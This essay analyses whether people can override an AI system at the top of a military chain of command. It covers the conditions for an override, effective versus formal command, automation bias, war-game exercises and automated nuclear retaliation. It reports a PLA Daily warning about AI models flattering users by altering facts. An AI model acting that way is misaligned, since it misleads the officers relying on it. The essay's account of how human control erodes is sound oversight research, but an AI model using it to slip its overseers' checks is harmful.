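# Overriding an AI at the top of a chain of command

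## Chains of command and the conditions for an override

A chain of command is the line of authority along which orders pass down an organisation and reports pass up. Armies have the strictest ones, while ministries, police forces and large companies have looser versions. An AI system can enter such a chain at any point, but it is probably hardest to correct at the top, because everyone who might notice a fault is then its subordinate. To correct it, those people must be able to tell that it is malfunctioning and stop its orders from taking effect. Their interference can also do damage, because a person who overrules a system that is usually right will often replace a good order with a worse one.

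### How a chain of command works

For example, a headquarters in the capital might oversee a regional command in the north, which oversees a unit of a hundred engineers who look after roads and bridges. Headquarters orders the regional command to open a supply road by Friday. The regional command orders the unit to repair a bridge on that road. The unit reports that it has no steel, the regional command passes the report up, and headquarters either finds steel or moves the date.

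Under the U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025), the chain of command is simple and direct so that orders pass from top to bottom quickly and with little risk of being misread. Subordinates send official communication up the same chain. Everyone in the Army must carry out a senior's legal orders strictly and promptly. Commanders hold their authority through their grade and assignment.

The duty to obey does not depend on the senior being right. It covers all legal orders, wise or foolish, and the authority belongs to the post. When a new colonel takes over the regional command on Monday, the engineers must obey from Monday, before anyone knows whether the colonel is any good. A sound reason for this arrangement is that headquarters may know a flood is coming down the valley when the engineers do not, so an order that looks pointless to engineers at the bridge can still make good sense.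 The drawback is that a bad order passes down the chain as quickly as a good one and is just as binding.

An AI system placed above headquarters would take in reports from every region, work out what each region should do, and issue orders for headquarters to pass down. The U.S. Army could not give such a system formal command under its 2025 rules, which reserve command for commissioned and warrant officers and exclude all civilians except the President. The system could still hold effective command if officers signed whatever it produced. The engineers would see no difference between formal and effective command, because either way they would receive an order from the regional command in the usual format and have to obey it.

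Commanders also remain accountable for everything their command does or fails to do, even when they delegate the work. An officer who forwards the AI's order is therefore accountable for the result, which gives the officer a reason to check the order but doesn't make it easier to check.

### What counts as a malfunction

Malfunction means output that the people responsible for the system would reject if they knew the facts. A system can run exactly as its builders wrote it and still malfunction in this sense. An order that the people below merely dislike does not qualify. The fault can come from bad data, faulty inference, a wrong goal or a departure from instructions:

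- Bad data: a clerk enters last month's survey as this week's, and the system orders the engineers to drive over a bridge that has since collapsed.
- Faulty inference: the engineers have kept their radios off for a day to save batteries. The system correctly records the silence, wrongly concludes that the unit is lost, and orders the region to send a replacement.
- Wrong goal: headquarters has set the system to minimise vehicle losses, so it orders every truck to stay in its garage while the villages across the river run out of food.
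- Departure from instructions: headquarters has forbidden any move across the provincial border without its consent, and the system orders the engineers across anyway.

Different people are most likely to notice each of these faults. The engineers can see that the bridge is gone, but they probably do not know what headquarters forbade, so the border order will look ordinary to them. The garage order may seem reasonable to each driver, and only someone who works out the total for the whole region will see that it is absurd.

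### Override, refusal, veto and shutdown

An override cancels or replaces the system's order so that the organisation acts differently. Suppose the system has ordered a convoy over the collapsed bridge. The regional commander can override the system by cancelling the order and sending the convoy round by the ford. If the convoy's captain only refuses to go, the region may send another captain. A veto blocks an order before it takes effect, which headquarters can do by withholding its signature where the order requires one. Shutdown switches the system off but leaves its existing orders standing, so convoys already on the road will keep driving until somebody recalls them. Headquarters also loses whatever the system was doing well.

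The timing of a correction matters too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person halts, modifies or overrides a single output before it does harm, from the slower work of developers, who watch a system over many tasks and then retrain or redesign it. The paper adds a layer for compliance officers, who enforce regulations and contracts. Retraining may prevent bad orders next month, but it would come too late to help the convoy.

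Having a human in the loop differs from having one on the loop in what happens when the human does nothing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so an officer who is asleep or out of radio contact blocks the order. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person intervenes, so the order would go through in the same situation. The officer in the loop in effect holds a veto, but its value depends on whether the officer reads each order before signing it. Someone who approves hundreds of orders a day may slip into automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it.

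### Wiener and the feedback loop

The worry that people might be unable to stop their own machine in time goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they built. Part of his evidence was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that if a machine works faster than people can follow, their criticism of it may be correct but come too late to matter.

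Wiener's point was about information as well as speed. He called human action "a feedback action", meaning that people act, look at the result and adjust. The power to change a machine's course is therefore useless to somebody who lacks the information to use it. He compared a paralysed patient, who cannot move, with one who has locomotor ataxia. The ataxic patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but cannot stand up either, because he gets no signals from his limbs about where they are. A headquarters is in the ataxic patient's position if its orders go out perfectly but the reports it receives are late or wrong.

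People can intervene too late even when the machine is slow. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory set to maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also applied the argument to war. He expected that learning machines might one day program the pushing of the button, and that they would have to learn from war games because nobody could supply enough experience of real war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, this wrong-goal malfunction could lead the machine to win on points while sacrificing national survival.

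Wiener did not test human supervisors. He argued that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody can step in, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. His argument leaves room for correction when the action is slow, reversible and visible.

More recent work has turned his remark about feedback into a general account of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as being able to set goals one could plausibly reach and then reaching them reliably. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that repeats until the goal is met. For example, a thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads again.

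Any step can fail while the others work. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the crew, without reliable speed readings, lost control of the aircraft. In the case of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger to its O-ring seals in cold weather, but NASA managers under schedule pressure launched anyway. Intervention fails when the brakes do not work, or when the right treatment reaches a patient too late.

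An AI at the top of a chain involves two such loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the system senses through reports, decides, and intervenes through orders. The people who might override it need an outer loop, in which they observe what the system is doing, judge it, and act on it. The outer loop becomes less reliable when it shares parts with the inner one. If headquarters checks the system's orders against the same reports the system used, a false report corrupts both the orders and the check.

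Chin and colleagues make two further points that apply to a chain of command. The first is that a control loop needs enough capacity to handle the disturbances it meets, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can't control it, and a headquarters that reviews orders every evening is not much better placed when the system issues them every minute. The second is that forcing the parts of an organisation into line with its goals usually narrows what those parts can do when something unexpected happens. A duty of prompt obedience looks like a case of this, because it keeps the engineers working to headquarters' plan but removes some of the responses they would otherwise have had to a bad order. The paper is conceptual, so the size of that loss is still an empirical question.

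### The five conditions

When the outer loop is inside a chain of command, an override needs five things. Someone has to detect the fault. Someone must also have the authority to cancel or replace the order, be willing to use it, have enough time before the order takes effect, and have a working means of doing it. For the convoy, this could mean an engineer who has seen the broken bridge, a regional commander who is authorized to reroute traffic and prepared to contradict the system, an hour to act, and a radio that reaches the trucks.

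Researchers on human oversight have arrived at similar lists. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that a person can oversee a system effectively only with causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it), self-control, and fitting intentions. Detection falls under epistemic access, and willingness mostly under fitting intentions. Causal power covers means and, it seems, much of authority, because Sterz and colleagues class as "pseudo-options" both a stop button that does not work and a setting where the human's actions have no effect by default. Gaube and colleagues name only two requirements for stepping in, the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out, but they also count the overseers' motivation and the time available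 among the factors that affect whether oversight works.

It helps to distinguish the authority to cancel an order from the means of doing so, because different people in a chain of command often hold them. A sergeant may have the radio but no right to cancel a convoy's order, while the general who has that right may have no contact with the convoy.

The pessimistic argument about overriding an AI is that an override can be unreliable even if each of these conditions is fairly likely to hold, because all five must hold at once. Suppose each holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then all five hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and people fail to stop about two thirds of malfunctions. To stop 80% of them, each condition would have to hold about 96% of the time. The initial 80% is illustrative rather than measured, so the 33% should not be trusted as a forecast.

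### Where the multiplication misleads

The assumption that the five conditions are independent is weak. If each condition holds 80% of the time and nobody knows how they are correlated, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the conditions always fail together, and 0 if no two ever fail at the same time, because five separate failures at 20% each add up to 100% of the time.

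Some conditions tend to hold or fail together. Early detection leaves more time, and an obvious fault makes a hesitant officer more willing to override. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They treat this as a loss of self-control, but such a person has presumably stopped detecting faults as well. Because the conditions are linked in this way, the chance that all of them hold is higher than 33%, even if each still has an 80% chance of holding.

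Other conditions conflict with each other. The engineers at the bridge see the most but have the least authority, and the reverse is true of headquarters. Waiting for one more report makes an officer more certain that the order is wrong, but uses up the time for cancelling it. Where such trade-offs dominate, 33% is too high.

The multiplication also covers only one person with one chance to override. Gaube and colleagues think that effective oversight may often require spreading the work over several individuals, layers and organisations. If three officers each had an independent 33% chance of overriding a bad order, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. But officers in the same chain tend to share equipment and sources. In the table, every condition stays at 80% and only what the officers have in common changes.

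| Officers able to override | Nothing shared | One screen shared by all | One screen and one cancelling channel shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 70% | 64% | 57% |
| 10 | 98% | 80% | 64% |

Ten officers with separate sources of information would almost never all miss the same fault. But if they all watch one screen, they all miss the fault whenever the screen is wrong, so hiring more people can't raise the chance of catching it above 80%.

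One person does not have to meet all five conditions. The engineers can detect the need for an override and headquarters can authorize it, even though neither can do both. This adds a sixth condition, that the engineers' report reaches headquarters. If the probability of that is 0.8, the single-chance probability of an override falls from 33% to 26%.

All of these percentages count the faulty orders that people stop, but not the sound orders they stop by mistake. An officer who cancelled every order would score perfectly, even though the supply road would never open. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who trusted a system too little, or themselves too much, overrode accurate outputs. The most demanding standard in Gaube and colleagues therefore requires overseers to step in on erroneous outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that people and system together do better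 than either would separately.

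## Command in name and command in practice

Armies write down who may give orders to whom, but these rules only establish formal command, the recognised right to issue orders that others must follow. They don't record effective command, which belongs to whoever or whatever decides in practice what the organisation orders. The written rules therefore aren't enough to check authority, even though they make it look like the easiest of the five conditions for an override to check.

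Suppose a regional commander signs every convoy route that a planning system proposes. A commander who studies each route and agrees with it still has effective command of the convoys, but one who signs because the system is usually right has handed command to the system, even though the paperwork looks the same.

### A test for effective command

One test of who commands in practice is how often a different order goes out when people disagree with the system's output. Frequency matters because almost anyone with the right to sign could have sent a different order. If a regional commander dislikes 200 routes a year and changes two, that right gives the commander little control.

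Judging who holds effective command requires knowing how often officers would have chosen differently from the system, as well as how many orders they changed. Suppose two headquarters each handle 1,000 orders a year and each change 18, an override rate of 1.8%. At the first, the officers would have chosen differently in 20 cases, so their view prevailed in 90% of the disagreements and they hold effective command. At the second, they would have chosen differently in 300 cases and their view prevailed in only 6%, so the system holds effective command.

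A headquarters could test whether its officers command in practice or only in name by picking some orders at random and having an officer write down a decision before seeing the system's. When the two decisions differ, the final order shows which one prevailed. It doesn't show which one was right, because the officer may have had a good reason to defer, such as the system having information that a ford was flooded.

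The officer also has to work from the original reports. An officer who starts from the system's summary will tend to agree with a recommendation built on the same summary, and the test will wrongly count this as independent agreement. Disagreement can also disappear because the system changes its recommendation to match the officer's view. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reported a warning in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, about AI models that alter the facts to match their users' biases. An officer with such a system would keep effective command but might be worse informed than an officer without one.

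### From summaries to orders

An AI system's role in producing orders can range from summarising reports, through ranking options, drafting orders or assigning tasks to particular people, to issuing the orders itself. A larger role doesn't always give the system more command in practice.

Suppose 40 reports about the northern roads reach headquarters and a system condenses them into one page. Headquarters still writes the orders, so the system is not formally in command. But if the page leaves out the engineers' report that a bridge has collapsed, headquarters will send the convoy over that bridge, and nobody there will have reason to object. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's point that a system that chooses what people see, without disclosing what it left out, has power over their "cognitive intake".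 Johnson asks how much more human agency there is in a decision based on such material than in one a machine carries out alone.

When an AI ranks the options, the officer has a real choice, but usually a narrow one. There might be 20 ways to supply the north, and the screen shows only the three that the system ranked highest. The system excluded the other 17 using weights for fuel, time and risk that an engineer set, perhaps a year earlier. If the officer would have preferred one of those 17, the system determined the order, even though the officer chose freely among the three.

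*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay published by the US National Defense University, describes how this changes the officer's job. An officer using a simple analytic tool makes the decision, and everyone can see who made it. When a system filters and ranks the options beforehand, the officer becomes more of a supervisor, who still has the authority to decide but has less time and a narrower view. If the system is more autonomous still, human authority moves to the people who design, program and authorise it. Responsibility spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it gets harder to say whose decision a bad order was.

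Annett and Giordano also say that people question a fast and consistent system measurably less, but they give no measurements. Their argument about ranking doesn't depend on that claim, since the 17 routes are missing however alert the officer is. This is a problem for overriding the system, because the engineer who could correct the weights is probably outside the chain of command and away from headquarters when the convoy leaves.

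The difficulty with drafts is mostly the effort of changing them. Signing a draft order takes a moment, while rewriting it can take an hour, and the gap widens as drafts get longer. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by instructor Thad Weist, describes how this problem arose in a two-week exercise at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. A language model acted as a corps headquarters, and 61 students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division below it. In earlier years, the intelligence and executive summaries from the higher headquarters had rarely exceeded three pages. The model's averaged 20 and included an updated commander's intent (what the commander wants to achieve) and guidance on reallocating air support.

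One medical service officer with little experience of targeting was responsible for playing the corps. Weist counts it as a benefit that the model let a non-specialist produce guidance across several specialities. But the officer was also the person best placed to correct that guidance, and was badly equipped to judge it. Weist warns of automation bias for this reason, but does not report how often the officer or the students changed what the model produced, so readers cannot tell from the article who held effective command.

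The exercise also had a feedback problem. The staff fed the model's summaries back into it as reference material, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's order of march five days ahead. Weist presents this as the exercise's most significant discovery. Annett and Giordano worry about a similar problem in real operations, where a system that learns the effects of its orders through its own data can confirm its own assumptions. The exercise had no real enemy whose movements could be compared with the projections, so it could not show whether they were accurate.

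### Centaurs and minotaurs

The next level, where a system assigns tasks to individuals, is already common in civilian work. Whether armies will follow is disputed. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons, coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines, as a centaur's human head directs its horse's body. His model was C-RAM, a computer-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without human supervision, but US doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement so that it does not hit friendly forces.

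Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect that in many mixed teams AI will direct the people, rather than the reverse. The minotaur of the title had a bull's head on a man's body.

Sparrow and Henschke begin by observing that AI is progressing faster than robotics. Machines can already combine drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals to identify and rank targets, but they struggle to tow a gun through mud, load it, or clear a building. Sparrow and Henschke think the success of drones has hidden this gap, because the air contains few obstacles and a drone has little to pick up. On land and at sea, it will often be easier to replace planners than people who do physical work.

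Sparrow and Henschke's next premise is that faster direction gives an army an advantage in war. If a computer can allocate targets before the enemy has finished deciding, the army that lets it do so will tend to win, and its rivals will have to do the same. The moral version of their argument is that faster and better-informed direction would reduce friendly fire and save soldiers' lives.

They also argue that an AI's advice will eventually have the psychological and perhaps the institutional force of an order. The US Army has been developing a headset that overlays tactical data on what a soldier sees, and it has asked industry about adding AI that detects targets and helps with planning. A soldier whose headset marks a figure as a threat is unlikely to contradict it, especially if it has usually been right. Whether the soldier would be wrong to contradict a better-informed system is a separate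 question.

The claim about advice matters most of the three for overriding but has the least direct evidence. Sparrow and Henschke rely on general research on automation bias. They suspect that C-RAM and Phalanx, a similar close-in gun system, are already minotaurs, because the operator is "unlikely to gainsay the machine". That is close to the test above, but they give no figures for how often operators decline to fire.

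The civilian examples are more concrete. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms decide which goods to ship, and handheld devices tell workers what to collect and where. The storage system puts goods wherever they will be quickest to fetch, so products have no fixed place and workers could not find them without it. In long-haul trucking, logistics software assigns loads and routes, while sensors track the driver's speed and performance. Some drivers get automatic penalties for infractions.

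These two jobs fail the test in different ways. Of the five conditions, the warehouse worker lacks detection, because someone with no independent view about where a kettle is has no basis for disagreeing. The truck driver probably lacks willingness, because a driver may know that a road is closed but risks a penalty for leaving the route.

But neither example puts a machine above the managers. Amazon's executives can change the algorithm whenever they like, so the examples are good evidence that AI can direct manual workers but give little reason to expect it to direct generals. Sparrow and Henschke are more cautious about an AI general, which they say is not yet feasible and would depend on simulations that represent real terrain, weapons and people accurately enough for an AI to learn from.

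They also concede that the answer depends on where one draws the team's boundary. A squad led by an AI is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands that AI, the larger unit may be a centaur. Even an AI general would presumably have civilian leaders who set its war aims. Chin and colleagues likewise treat control as always relative to who has it and at what level, so people can lose it at a low level and keep it at a higher one.

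A claim about who has effective command has to specify which orders it covers. For example, ministers might decide whether to hold a province while an AI decides which bridge the engineers cross. The ministers could correct the AI if its war aims were wrong, but they would be badly placed to notice that it was sending engineers to a bridge that had been destroyed.

### Scharre's reply

Scharre and Sparrow (2023), in *AI*, a podcast debate for the US Army War College, agreed on more than their metaphors suggest. Scharre accepted that AI had become good at the information processing and decision-making that militaries call command and control. His centaur metaphor came from chess, where teams of a person and a program for a while beat both people and programs playing alone. He conceded that programs are now so strong that the person "just gets in the way".

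Scharre's main reply was that people choose how to use a technology. China and the United States, for instance, use facial recognition very differently because their governments and societies have made different choices. Even in chess, a person can be what Garry Kasparov calls a shepherd, who picks the right program for a job and lets it work. Scharre also argued that some tasks should stay with people even if machines do them better, because decisions about force are the core of the military profession.

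A shepherd has much less chance to intervene than a centaur. The shepherd can replace the program after a bad game but does not correct its moves. In a military headquarters, this would mean that people could withdraw a planning system after a failed campaign but would not check any of its orders during the campaign.

Scharre also expected armies to be slow to adopt AI. He estimated that AI made up about 1% of the US defence budget in 2023, and recalled how cavalry officers had resisted the tank. He thought armies might be especially reluctant to use a system whose moves looked strange to them, even if they paid off later. Sparrow had seen some of this reluctance. When he asked people who said that AI would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, few said yes. By April 2026, however, Annett and Giordano were describing a US military that was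 rapidly scaling up its use of AI, including through a service called GenAI.MIL.

Sparrow answered that it is a mistake to look only at acknowledged hierarchies. An army might adopt AI command because of what its enemy is doing, or what it thinks its enemy is doing. It might also come to rely on AI without ever deciding to. If officers use a chatbot for routine correspondence, and some of that correspondence turns out to be important, AI will spread through the bureaucracy even if official policy forbids it. Scharre's reply works well against a proposal to appoint an AI general, which somebody could vote down, but less well against gradual deference, because nobody chooses it at any single moment.

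### The Chinese AI commander

The best-known example of an AI at the top of a chain of command comes from China. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, a 2024 South China Morning Post story by Chen, describes a "virtual commander" built by researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. They modelled it on human commanders, including their flaws, and gave it supreme command authority in large computer war games involving all branches of the PLA. They confined it to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

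Chen cites the rule "The Party commands the gun", under which only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. The rule governs formal command, and it would exclude an independent-minded human general as firmly as an AI. It does not limit how heavily the commission may rely on an AI system's advice.

Chen's account rests mainly on a reading of one journal paper, and the researchers describe their work more modestly. Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), in *Virtual commander’s operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, set out to improve the software that the PLA uses to test campaign plans, in which the simulated headquarters could not make intelligent decisions. Their virtual commander imitates a human commander's thinking so that the simulation can run without people. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* likewise describes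 it as a stand-in when too few human commanders are available. "Supreme command authority" therefore probably meant that a program acted as the top commander in a simulation.

Another reason for caution is a story the same newspaper ran earlier in 2024, which cited a different paper in the same journal to report that a Chinese military AI was talking to commercial chatbots. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) examined that paper and found that the military AI did not exist. The researchers had proposed a design for one, and their "experiments" consisted of three prompts typed into public chatbots.

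Even if Chen's story is entirely accurate, it is weak evidence about overriding, because a war game with no people in the loop has nobody who could disagree with the virtual commander. The American college exercise was far smaller, but it had 61 people serving under the machine.

Later Chinese work has focused on lower levels of command and come closer to real use. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes an AI agent that supports decisions at battalion level and beats human commanders by 43% in decision speed. The story relies on a paper in Command Control and Simulation, the same journal behind both earlier stories. CW Pakistan says the PLA has reportedly deployed the agent, whereas 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* describes a simulated amphibious assault, with the agent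 designed to sit beside the commander. In both accounts, the agent has the role of a staff officer with no formal authority. Its speed still matters for command in practice, because a commander who stops to work out an independent answer loses the time the agent saved.

The PLA insists in print that people remain in charge. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched PLA Daily by keyword and found that the number of articles asserting the human commander's final authority over AI rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number mentioning AI at all rose 2.6-fold. Lim cautions that an official newspaper is evidence of what the institution is committed to saying, not of what its officers believe.

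The PLA affirms its commanders' authority, but it has been losing its most senior ones. By January 2026, five of the six men whom Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone, including the chief of the Joint Staff Department. In Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that AI help with decisions especially appeals to the PLA's leaders because few of their officers have ever fought in a war. An inexperienced officer has less knowledge to weigh against the system's recommendation. The system could therefore determine more and more of the orders even if the rule that the commander decides stays the same.

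### A general and his chatbot

An American case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a commander or an AI is making the decisions. In October 2025, news reports said that Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, was using ChatGPT to make military decisions. His words in U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025) were vaguer, and he did not name ChatGPT. When a reporter asked what questions he put to chatbots, he answered that "chat and I" had become "really close lately". He said he had been asking about individual decision-making and trying to build models to help with it, including for personal decisions that affect his organisation and its readiness.

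The Eighth Army later told Blaze Media that Taylor had used no AI tools to make personnel, operational or command decisions, and had only been learning and exploring (*US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*). It did not confirm which chatbot he meant. It said commanders and their staff remained solely responsible for all operational and personnel decisions.

That kind of responsibility comes with formal command, which nobody had seriously suggested Taylor had given away. Determining whether a chatbot had settled anything would require knowing what he would have decided without it, and neither his remark nor the correction shows that. The available evidence doesn't support the headline that a chatbot was making a general's decisions.

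The more routine uses may matter more. In DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*, Taylor said his command regularly used AI to predict supply needs, and he mentioned writing weekly reports with it. The people above a headquarters know it largely through its reports, so a system that writes them influences what those people think there is to decide, even though these low-level uses look harmless.

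### An unused right

If a government formally appointed an AI to command, people would know they needed a way to overrule it, and officers and lawyers would debate who could countermand its orders. Where an AI commands only in practice, a human commander already has the formal authority to overrule it at any time, so nobody has an obvious reason to check whether the commander still has the knowledge and inclination to use that authority.

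The commander may not notice either. Suppose a commander signs ten orders a week and, after reading them properly, would disagree with 2% of them, or about one every five weeks. If the commander stops reading, there is a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) that four weeks will pass without an order that reading would have changed. In that time the commander would sign the same orders as a careful one, only faster, and could sincerely report being in charge.

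Over the years, commanders may also lose the ability to disagree with the AI. Sparrow doubts that human generals would keep their skills if machines fought the wars, so an army that planned to switch back to people in an emergency might have nobody good enough to take over. Until those skills are lost, a commander who realises that someone needs to step in could take back effective command at any moment, without asking permission, by reading the next order and deciding against it.

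## Automated nuclear retaliation

Governments have sometimes deliberately made an order hard to stop. The main example is nuclear retaliation. A state may want its missiles to launch even after an enemy has killed everyone entitled to give the order. It may also want its enemies to believe that nobody can call off a launch.

### Retaliation without leaders

Suppose only a president may order a nuclear launch, and an enemy kills the president by destroying the capital. The missiles may survive, but nobody has the authority to fire them. Strategists call this decapitation. An enemy who expects it to work has less reason to fear retaliation, which makes striking first more attractive.

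According to Blair (2014), neither superpower could risk absorbing a nuclear attack before retaliating during the Cold War, because the other could easily kill its key decision-makers or cut them off from their forces. Some Soviet insiders agreed. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles for over 30 years, told an American interviewer in 1993 that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their communications, launchers and missiles to survive an attack and respond. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reports his view that the Soviet Union therefore planned primarily to strike first in a crisis and considered launching under attack a much less attractive fallback.

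Both plans require leaders to act on evidence that may be wrong. An alternative is pre-delegation, which means granting authority in advance to act when stated conditions are met. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. An attacker then gains less by killing the president, but more people are in a position to launch by mistake. Automation goes further, because a machine checks whether the conditions are met and may also act on the result.

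Such a machine could make leaders more patient. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) suggests that the Soviet system partly served to let leaders ride out a first strike without losing the chance to retaliate. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait to see whether warheads landed, instead of launching within minutes over what might be a radar fault. This would reduce the danger from false warnings but add a danger from the machine itself. The research organisation RAND treats a false indication of attack by the Soviet system as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war.

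### Threats that nobody can withdraw

The other reason to make an override difficult is credibility. Suppose country A threatens to use a nuclear weapon if country B sends aircraft to help an ally. B has nuclear weapons too, so if the aircraft come, A's leader would do better to back down than to start a nuclear war. B knows this, so it sends the aircraft.

B should give in only if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance that A carries out the threat, *L* is what B would lose if A did, and *G* is what B gains by defying A. If *L* is 100 and *G* is 5, *p* has to exceed 5% for B to give in. A leader who is free to choose might carry out the threat only 1% of the time, which is below that threshold, but using a machine that nobody can stop might raise *p* to 90%.

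The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because only the other driver can then prevent a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this reasoning to automated launch. Public threats and hair-trigger alerts still leave the final choice to a person, whereas a computer does not take into account that a launch would be ruinous unless someone has programmed it to.

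Automating the threat works only if B knows about the machine and believes that A can't stop it, but that belief may not have to be very firm. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A has kept a secret override and would behave like the free leader, *p* falls from 90% to about 45%, still far above the 5% needed to deter B. On these invented numbers, B would have to be more than 95% sure of the override before defying A. If *G* were 50 instead of 5, a 50% suspicion would be enough for B to defy A. A state that automates its threats may therefore be able to keep a way of stopping a false launch, but this safeguard weakens its credibility more when its rival has more at stake.

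### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of automated retaliation, Perimeter, which Western writers usually call Dead Hand. It entered service in the mid-1980s as a backup to the ordinary nuclear command system, Kazbek. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the sensors and the handover of authority, while Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia’s Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes the journalist David Hoffman's account of the crew. Together they give roughly this sequence:

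1. Leaders who feared that they were under nuclear attack switched the system on and gave permission in advance for a launch. Duty officers hurried to a hardened bunker deep underground.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors registered one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
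4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were dead too, and launch authority passed to the crew in the bunker.
5. The crew could then launch command rockets. These carried transmitters instead of warheads and, as Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, explains, relayed the launch order in flight to all surviving land- and submarine-based missiles.

According to Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, if the link still worked, the system would wait, probably for 15 minutes to an hour. If it found no further signs of attack in that time, it would shut down, on the assumption that surviving officials could decide for themselves.

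In an ordinary chain of command, an order tends to stall when contact with whoever gave it is lost. Perimeter reversed this by making loss of contact with the leadership one of the conditions for launch. Leaders who were alive but cut off could not have countermanded the launch, and their silence would have counted as evidence that they were dead.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter top secret for years. That makes it a poor example of Schelling's steering wheel, because a machine can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Perimeter fits the aim of preserving retaliation much better. The secret may have leaked early enough to have some deterrent effect, since Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, say that the United States learned of Perimeter and signalled that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly.

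### Disagreement over how automatic it was

Surikov said he and his subordinates had designed a fully automatic trigger, in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of a general named Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". However, Korobushin had told the same interviewer months earlier that the system existed.

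Part of the disagreement may be about names. Rijmenants (2010) summarises an interview with another Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev, who described Dead Hand as one of two triggers for the command missiles. The missiles could therefore have entered service with a human trigger even if Akhromeev blocked the automatic one. That would fit the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, which draws on Hoffman's book. In this account, the Soviets considered letting a computer alone order retaliation, but eventually deployed a system that left the decision to a small group of junior officers.

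The version of Perimeter with a crew seems most likely for the 1980s, but the interviews can't settle the matter. Hines and colleagues warn that many of their Soviet subjects were uncomfortable with the questions and with tape recorders, and that some records rest on notes or memory. The record of Surikov's interview is a summary from notes. Less is known about the present system. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Ryabikhin says that its capabilities are unknown and that reports of AI software at its core are unconfirmed.

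### What the crew could have known

If Perimeter had a crew, the crew had the authority to withhold the launch and could do so by doing nothing. Of the five conditions for an override, detection was the one they mostly lacked.

The officers would have known that their leaders had given permission, that the sensors had registered an explosion, and that the communication lines were cut. From inside a sealed bunker, they could not have known whether the leaders were dead or just out of contact. They would also have had trouble telling a massive American attack from a single explosion, perhaps an accident with a Soviet warhead, that had wrecked a communications centre. Such an accident could have met both of the machine's tests by setting off the sensors and cutting the lines, so the loss of contact would have been only weak confirmation that the sensors had detected an attack.

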